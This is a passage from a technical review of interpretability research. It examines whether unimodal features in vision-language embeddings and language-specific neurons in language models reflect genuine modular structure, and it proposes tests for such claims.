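If the offsets are at right angles to all content, the two middle terms are zero and the last term is the same for every pair. A correct caption with x · t = 0.8 and a wrong one with 0.3 might then score 0.6 and 0.1, so the correct one still ranks higher. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, prove that the ranking also stays the same when the modality-specific part varies between inputs, as long as it remains at right angles to the content.

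The offset confounds the search for unimodal parts. A direction that includes some of m_I will respond more to pictures than to captions, even if the rest of it represents something both can express.

### Scoring features by modality

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, gave each feature k a modality dominance score. They ran m matching pairs of pictures and captions through the model and averaged the picture's share of the activation:

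R(k) = (1/m) × the sum over pairs i of I_ik / (I_ik + T_ik)

I_ik is the feature's activation on picture i, and T_ik is its activation on the picture's caption. If these are 3 and 1, the pair contributes 0.75. A feature is image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all features, text-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation below the mean, and cross-modal otherwise. One image-dominant feature responded to repeating patterns and another to ocean blue. The text-dominant features included one for affectionate couples and one for strong emotion.

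The labels are relative to the other features in the model. If the mean score is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.05, a feature that responds equally to both modalities scores 0.50 and counts as image-dominant. The formula also goes wrong for negative activations, which CLIP's own coordinates can have. A later version of the work, *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, uses absolute values to avoid this, but then a coordinate that is +2 on a picture and −2 on its caption scores 0.50, the same as one that is +2 on both.

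Removing the features had modest effects in the expected directions. Yan and colleagues measured the probability that a gender classifier gave to the original label. For pictures, this probability fell from 0.834 to 0.785 when they removed the image-dominant features and to 0.815 when they removed random ones. For text, it fell from 0.709 to 0.639 when they removed the text-dominant features and to 0.699 when they removed random ones. In the later version, which tested image and caption classification more generally, removing the matching group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points more than removing the same number of random coordinates.

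That test also labels only 44 of 1,024 coordinates (about 4%) as cross-modal, whereas in the paper's distributions at least a third of every model's features are cross-modal. It is therefore unclear which coordinates the researchers removed.

### Features that fire for one modality

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. Their modality score divides a feature's average activation on pictures by the sum of its averages on pictures and captions. Yan and colleagues' measure instead computes the picture's share of the activation in each picture-caption pair and averages those shares, so the two can disagree. For example, if a feature has an activation of 10 on one picture, 1 on the captions of nine other pictures, and 0 on everything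 else, averaging the shares over the ten pairs gives 0.10, so the feature looks textual. Dividing the averages gives 0.53, so it looks shared.

In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and features specific to one modality accounted for almost all of the total activation. By this measure, even embeddings trained to match pictures with captions consist mostly of unimodal features.

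Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether these features only encode the offset by projecting the embeddings onto each feature's direction and measuring how well the result distinguished pictures from captions. A direction that follows the offset scores near 100%, and one at right angles to it scores about 50%. Many of the most active features separated the two well. But a substantial number, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, scored close to 50% even though they fired almost exclusively for one modality, so their directions must encode something other than modality.

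The autoencoder's threshold can produce this combination. Suppose a feature's raw scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0.5 for pictures and 0 for captions. The best cut-off would identify the modality only 60% of the time. But if the autoencoder discards all scores below 4, the feature fires about seven times as often on pictures as on captions, so it looks unimodal. The autoencoder also limits how many features can be active at once, which can widen the difference further.

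Papadimitriou and colleagues then looked for links between picture features and caption features. They gave each pair a bridge score, which is the strength of the two features' co-activation on matching inputs multiplied by the cosine similarity of their directions. For example, a picture feature for surfboards had strong links to a cluster of caption features about surfing. They conclude that unimodal features together connect the modalities.

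The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on chance. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained theirs from different random seeds, the average similarity between matched features was only 0.16. For the 512 most active of the 4,096 features, which account for about 99% of the activation, it was 0.92. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) shows that features with similar directions can still have different effects. Li removed a feature from a vision encoder, separately removed the matching feature found by an autoencoder with another seed, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. Depending on the layer and model, the changes were close for 12% to 70% of pairs. Li didn't test modality, but a label such as "image-only" is hard to treat as a fact about the model if retraining the autoencoder gives a feature with a different effect.

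### One concept, two features

An autoencoder can also split a shared concept into two features. Suppose a picture of a surfboard has the embedding s + m_I and a caption about one has s + m_T, where s represents the surfboard, m_I and m_T represent the modalities, and all three vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The autoencoder could learn s, m_I and m_T as three features. The surfboard feature would then be active for both modalities, and every input would need two active features.

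It could instead learn s + m_I and s + m_T as single features. The reconstruction is just as exact, but each input needs only one active feature. The usual sparsity penalty (the sum of each activation times the length of its direction) falls from 2 to about 1.41. Training therefore favours one surfboard feature for pictures and another for captions, although the embeddings contain a single direction for surfboards.

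The two split features would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and would be active together on matching pairs, so they would get a high bridge score. Some of the links that Papadimitriou and colleagues found may therefore join two halves of one concept. The threshold explains the near-neutral features better than the split does, because s + m_I contains a large share of the offset and would be a good classifier of modality.

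Dhimoïla and colleagues tested for splitting with artificial embeddings whose true features they knew. They compared a standard autoencoder with an "aligned" one, trained with a small extra reward for giving matching pictures and captions similar activations. They added the reward on the assumption that a truly shared feature should have the same average squared activation in both modalities.

When the artificial data contained shared features, the standard autoencoder learned spurious unimodal ones. The activations of its features had an average similarity of 0.29 to the true ones. The aligned version did better, at 0.52, but was still far from a full recovery. Both reconstructed the data almost perfectly, so the spurious features couldn't be detected from reconstruction quality. When the concepts had different directions in the two modalities, the autoencoders did about equally well (0.83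 and 0.81), so the extra reward didn't produce false shared features.

On real embeddings from six models, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, most features in the aligned autoencoders were active for both modalities. A few very active unimodal features behaved like constant offsets, while others captured content particular to one modality, such as badly cropped pictures or patterns of names in text. Papadimitriou and colleagues had found almost the opposite balance in three of the same model families. The two studies differ in their data, type of autoencoder and use of the extra reward, but the contrast shows that a count of unimodal features establishes little by itself.

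### Removing the unimodal features

If unimodal features hold only offsets and modality-specific content, removing them should leave a model able to match pictures with captions. Dhimoïla and colleagues did this and measured the fall in recall, which is how often the right match appears among the top results. Negative numbers mean recall rose.

| Model | Standard autoencoder | Aligned autoencoder |
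|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP-L | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

With the aligned autoencoder, removing the unimodal features barely affects retrieval in five of the models. CLIP is an exception to the abstract's claim that the removal does no harm. The result for CLIP also depends on the type of autoencoder, since retrieval fell by only about 0.05 with two ordinary designs that lack the extra reward. All these figures start from the autoencoder's reconstructions rather than the embeddings themselves, and the reconstructions miss 11% to 26% of the variance in the embeddings.

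The same removal almost closed the modality gap. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured the distance from each picture and each caption to its tenth-nearest picture, and after the removal the two sets of distances largely overlapped. Liang and colleagues' older method, which shifts pictures and captions so that their averages match, left the two sets of distances clearly apart and made retrieval worse. The gap must therefore be more than a constant offset.

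The shared features predictably support matching, because the extra reward pushes whatever pictures and captions have in common into them. The retrieval test covers only half of a double dissociation. The other half would test whether removing the image-only features makes the model worse at a task that depends only on the picture, such as detecting a bad crop, while removing the shared features does not.

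## When separation counts as modular structure

Even if French and Chinese neurons show a complete double dissociation, whether the two sets are modules depends on how "module" is defined and on whether a network without modules could have produced the same result.

### What "module" has meant

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave "modularity" its best-known sense in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He applied it to input systems, such as vision and speech parsing, which give the rest of the mind information about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that Fodor listed nine features and counted a system as modular if it had most of them to an appreciable degree. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that the system can use only its inputs and the information it stores itself. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal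 lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you measure them, evidently because your visual system can't use what you learned by measuring.

A set of French neurons could have some of the features of Fodor's modules. It could serve only French, and damage to it could cause a characteristic kind of failure. Other features don't help to identify modules in a language model. Fodor's modules operate automatically, but so does every neuron in a dense model. His modules are also largely innate, whereas a model learns its weights.

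Encapsulation is the hardest criterion to meet. A neuron in layer 20 reads the residual stream, which contains whatever earlier layers have added about the topic, the speaker or an accompanying picture. Its input weights might still filter out most of this information. Researchers could check by keeping a French word fixed while changing the topic of the preceding text. If the neuron's activation barely changes, the neuron is encapsulated in practice, although the architecture doesn't enforce this.

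In 2006, the philosopher Peter Carruthers dropped the requirement that modules be encapsulated and allowed them to share parts. According to the encyclopedia, he requires only that damage can impair modules separately and that other systems can't monitor their internal processing. Overlapping sets of neurons could meet the first condition but would probably fail the second, because later layers can read everything a neuron writes to the residual stream.

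*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a looser property, near-decomposability. Its example is a building with good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures even out within each room in hours and across the building in days. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the other rooms only in an aggregate way in the long run.

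In a modular network, neurons would strongly affect others in their own group and only weakly affect those in other groups. None of the scores for language-specific neurons measures these effects, so a list of French neurons could consist entirely of neurons that never influence one another. Neurons in the same layer can't influence one another directly, because a feed-forward block computes them all from the same input. To count as a module, a French set would therefore have to span several layers, and a small change to one of its neurons would have to affect later French neurons much more than other neurons.

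Researchers can also look for groups using only the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated neurons as points and weights as connections, then divided each network into 12 groups. They scored the division by its n-cut, which adds up the fraction of each group's connection weight that leads outside the group. For comparison, they made 50 random networks by shuffling the weights within each layer. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than the shuffled ones, its groups come from how the weights are arranged, not just from their sizes.

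An earlier paper by the same research group, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), treated a low n-cut as a sign of modularity. But a densely connected group of neurons may not have its own function. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), which groups neurons by similarity, distinguishes modularity in graph theory from functional modularity in engineering. The neurons a model needs for French might all fall into one of the 12 groups or be scattered across all of them. If they all fell into one, that would be good evidence for a module, because the clustering uses no information about language.

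### From double dissociation to modules

Neuropsychologists have long used double dissociations to infer which parts the mind has. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) gives the example of two patients with reading problems. One could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47% of irregular words. The other could read 90% of real words, but not even the simplest made-up words. A natural explanation is that reading uses one module for known words and another for spelling rules, and that each patient had damage to a different module.

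Tim Shallice examined this reasoning in a 1988 book. According to Bullinaria, he listed several systems without modules that can produce dissociations, such as overlapping processing regions. Dissociations can also be resource artefacts, which arise when two tasks depend on one resource to different degrees. Suppose mild damage leaves one patient at 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while severe damage to the same resource leaves another at 20% and 40%. The patients are better at different tasks, though they differ only in the severity of the damage. The second patient is worse at both tasks, which points to an artefact. In a damage matrix, comparing the entries within each column as well as within each row would reveal this.

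In 1988, Shallice saw no sign that two lesions in a properly distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, replied with an example from a network he and Shallice had built. The network had learned to pronounce 40 words by mapping spelling to meaning and then meaning to pronunciation.

All the words use the same network, but concrete words have more semantic features than abstract ones, so they make more use of a set of "clean-up" units, which feed back into the meaning units and correct an approximate meaning. Abstract words depend more on the direct connections from spelling. Removing some of the direct connections mainly harmed abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete ones, even though the network had no component dedicated to either type of word. Plaut also found that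 individual lesions at the same location varied in their effects, and damage at either location could sometimes produce either deficit.

Bullinaria argues that the dispute is mostly about terminology, since the two locations contribute differently to the two types of word. He also warns that in small networks a single unit can act like a module. In his simulations, adding hidden units made the double dissociations disappear, leaving a single dissociation in which regular items survived more damage than irregular ones. He estimates that avoiding such artefacts can take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. Plaut's network had only 10 units in each hidden and clean-up layer.

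Size is only a partial safeguard, though. Bullinaria also reports that damage spread across a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones. Frequency and regularity both protect an item, but their effects change at different rates as damage increases. Languages also differ in how common they are in the training data and how predictable their text is, so the effects of these two factors could be mistaken for an effect of language.

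A single system can produce a double dissociation even without two separate lesions. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained one network to form the past tense of English verbs. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular verbs right. When they left the connections intact but hid the regular ending in 60% of cases during training, the scores were 38% and 97%. The low score on regular verbs in the second case came from incomplete training data. A model's poor performance in French may likewise come from training on little French text rather than from a fault in a French module.

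### How selection can imitate a boundary

Most language models have far more neurons than these networks, so removing random ones is unlikely to produce a double dissociation by accident. But researchers usually remove the neurons that matter most to one language, and this can produce a double dissociation even when every neuron serves both languages.

Suppose three units contribute these amounts to a model's performance in languages A and B:

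| Unit | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

Removing unit 1 reduces A's total by half and B's by a sixth. Removing unit 3 does the reverse. This is a double dissociation, but no boundary separates a part for A from a part for B.

The effect is stronger with many units. Suppose the contribution to A rises evenly from 0 to 1 across thousands of units, while the contribution to B falls from 1 to 0. If we remove a fraction r of the units, starting with those that contribute most to A, the losses are

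loss of A = 1 − (1 − r)²

loss of B = r²

The table compares this gradual arrangement with a network of two equal modules, where half the units serve only A and the other half serve only B.

| Units removed | A, gradual | B, gradual | A, two modules | B, two modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 0.04% | 4% | 0% |
| 10% | 19% | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 100% | 0% |

After 2% of the units are removed, the two networks are almost impossible to tell apart, and the gradual one has a damage ratio of 99 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues also removed the top 2% of neurons for each language. The resulting damage of several nats shows that the models depend heavily on those neurons, but a high damage ratio doesn't show that the rest of the network divides in the same way. To find a boundary, researchers would have to keep removing neurons until A is gone and check whether B remains.

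Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, came close to this experiment with code and general text. They repeatedly removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons, choosing those with the highest average absolute activation on code relative to general text, and recalculated the scores after each step. They also ran the procedure in reverse, to remove general text and keep code. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, accuracy on general text fell by 5% when accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%, and by 20% when accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%.

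If A had the same losses in the gradual example, B would lose about 4% and 31%. With two separate modules, B would lose nothing in either case. OPT's results are therefore closer to the gradual example. The comparison is rough, because accuracy isn't a simple sum of contributions and the general text still contained some code. Code and prose may also share many skills, in which case we wouldn't expect a clean boundary even in a modular network.

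### Separate parts that do the same job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, divided modularity into specialisation, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, where it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function. Reuse is easy to overlook because a damage matrix only measures separation.

They looked for modules among individual weights. They argue that a neuron can simply carry a signal, so two functions may share a neuron but use different weights to drive it. Their method freezes a trained network and gives every weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. It then adjusts these probabilities so that the network still performs one chosen task, while a penalty discourages keeping unnecessary weights. The final mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5. Inverting the mask removes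 those weights, which tests whether the network can perform the task without them.

In one experiment, the networks added two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own input and output units. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a feed-forward network, where guessing scores 1%.

| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
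| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 |
| All except that mask | 20 | 94 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 |
| All except that mask | 92 | 21 |

This is a clear double dissociation between two parts that perform the same operation, since the network had learned addition twice. A language model's French and Chinese neurons could likewise be two copies of one process, and the damage matrix would look the same as if they did different things.

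When the networks instead had to add or multiply using the same input and output units, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output and fewer in between. This suggests some specialisation by function. However, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so their overall intersection over union couldn't have exceeded 0.26. Csordás and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

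They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network must first bring c and d into the form in which it adds a and b. Spare capacity may also matter. They trained a network to recognise the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. The network could have reused its later layers, but it mostly learned new weights and began to share weights between tasks only when it ran out of free ones.

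The addition networks were small, and multilingual language models seem to share more, at least in their middle layers. Tezuka and Inoue found neurons that move sentences into a common region, and these would do the conversion that the addition networks failed to learn. But large language models can have a similar problem, as shown by the failure to share facts between two copies of English with separate tokens.

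### Overlap in an untrained model

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, applied selective pruning to an image classifier and to Mistral 7B. For each of 19 types of text, they removed neurons until Mistral's next-token accuracy on that text fell by about 20%. On average, they had to remove 3.4% of its neurons.

Many of the effects were selective. Removing the biology neurons, for example, left accuracy on high-school biology questions at 85% of its original level and on most other types of text at 96% or more. The neurons for philosophy papers were a clear exception. Removing them left accuracy on those papers at 78% but on EuroParl, a collection of European parliamentary proceedings, at only 44%. Removing the neurons selected for EuroParl itself did less damage there, leaving accuracy on EuroParl at 78% and on philosophy papers at 98%. One possible reason is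 that EuroParl is multilingual and some philosophy papers aren't in English, so the selection may have picked up neurons for other European languages.

Pochinkov and colleagues also divided each layer of Mistral into 128 clusters of neurons with similar input weights. The neurons selected for a type of text were concentrated in certain clusters, more so in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. This result connects the neurons' function to their weights, which the n-cut alone can't do, but it doesn't show that the neurons in a cluster work together.

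They also compared each model with an untrained copy that had random weights. If two types of text shared many selected neurons in the trained Mistral, they tended to share many in the untrained copy too. Pochinkov and colleagues interpret this as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a random network already contains subnetworks that training can build on. A simpler explanation is that similar texts contain similar tokens, which activate similar neurons even when the weights are random.

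In Mistral, training reduced the overlap between most pairs of text types, but related types, such as two collections of medical papers, kept their overlap or gained more. A study of languages could likewise subtract the separation found in an untrained model, ideally using several sets of random weights, since Pochinkov and colleagues used only one per model.

Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons strongly tied to one academic subject, and Saha and colleagues found separable subspaces in networks whose individual units showed no separation. Whether a network appears modular can therefore depend on the threshold used and on whether the analysis looks at individual units or subspaces.

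### Separation that comes from the input

The result from the untrained model suggests that differences in input and output, rather than modular organisation, could explain language-specific neurons. French and Chinese use different tokens, so some neurons near the input must respond differently to them however the model organises its computation. Near the output, the model has to raise the probability of "grand" for French and of a Chinese word for Chinese, so something there must also differ. A similar explanation could apply to unimodal neurons, because photographs and typed words also reach the model in different forms.

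This would explain why language-specific neurons are common near the input and output. But it leaves open what happens in between, where at least three arrangements are possible:

- The model reads and writes the languages with different neurons but shares the rest of the computation.
- The model performs the same computation separately in each language, as the networks did with the two additions.
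- The model performs different computations because the languages differ, for example by making adjectives agree in gender in French but not in Chinese.

Any of these could produce a double dissociation on French and Chinese text. To tell them apart, researchers need to vary tokens and language independently.

Serbian can help distinguish neurons specific to a language from neurons specific to its tokens, because people write it in both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. Researchers could select neurons using Serbian in Cyrillic, remove them, and test the model on Serbian in both alphabets and on Russian, which also uses Cyrillic. The removal should harm performance on Russian more than on Serbian in Latin letters if the neurons are specific to the tokens, and less if they are specific to the language. Two languages such as Spanish and Portuguese provide a weaker test because they share many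 words and much of their grammar as well as an alphabet.

Transliteration, such as writing Hindi in Latin letters, makes the same comparison possible for other languages. If a model has seen little text in this form, however, it would process it poorly even before any removal, and the tokenizer might cut it into short, unfamiliar pieces. Researchers should therefore check that the intact model understands the transliterated text.

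The cleanest baseline would be a model trained on two copies of English that use different tokens, where any separation between the copies must come from the tokens or from chance. Suppose removing the neurons for one copy raises the loss on that copy by 2 nats and barely affects the other. A similar result for French and Chinese would then not be evidence that the model organises its computation around the differences between those languages. The model could still contain two real modules that do the same work. Researchers could test for this duplication by moving the activations of one copy's neurons into the corresponding neurons of the other and checking whether the model still works, although finding the correspondence would be difficult.

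For pictures, the equivalent is an image of a printed word, which has the format of a photograph and the content of typed text. If removing the neurons for photographs harms the model's reading of words in images but not of typed words, the separation follows the format. If it harms neither, the neurons more likely serve visual content such as shapes and scenes.

### Tests for a claim of modularity

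A convincing claim that a set of neurons is a module should pass several tests, because each one rules out a different alternative:

- *Matched random sets.* These show how much harm any similar removal would do, provided they match the chosen set in size, layers and typical activation. One random set isn't enough. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, showed that apparent double dissociations in a single-route network can simply be the tails of a bell curve. If the difference in damage between two languages follows such a curve, about 23 in 1,000 random sets will favour each language by more than two standard deviations.
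- *A null split within one language.* Researchers can check a method of selecting neurons, like a subspace map, on two random halves of French text, where any separation comes from the method itself. A stricter version would compare French news with French fiction. If those separate as clearly as French and Spanish, the result isn't specific to languages.
- *Damage in both directions.* Each set must harm its own language more, in case one language is simply more fragile. The sets should also do similar amounts of damage overall, to exclude a resource artefact, and researchers should increase the damage until one language fails completely. The gradual example shows why, since removing a few units can give a nearly perfect result without any boundary.
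- *Tasks beyond next-token prediction.* Neurons that handle only spelling and word endings can have a large effect on text prediction. A module for French as a whole should also matter for understanding French questions when the answer is in English.
- *Several seeds.* A division can be an accident of one training run. In Gopinath and colleagues' small bilingual model, changing the random seed reversed which language had the more specialised routing. Repeating the training of a large model is expensive, so researchers may have to run this test on smaller ones.
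- *More than one choice of unit.* Removing neurons can miss a separation between weights or directions, while a flexible search over weights or subspaces can create a false one. If neurons, weights and subspaces all reveal the same division, it is less likely to be a product of the method.
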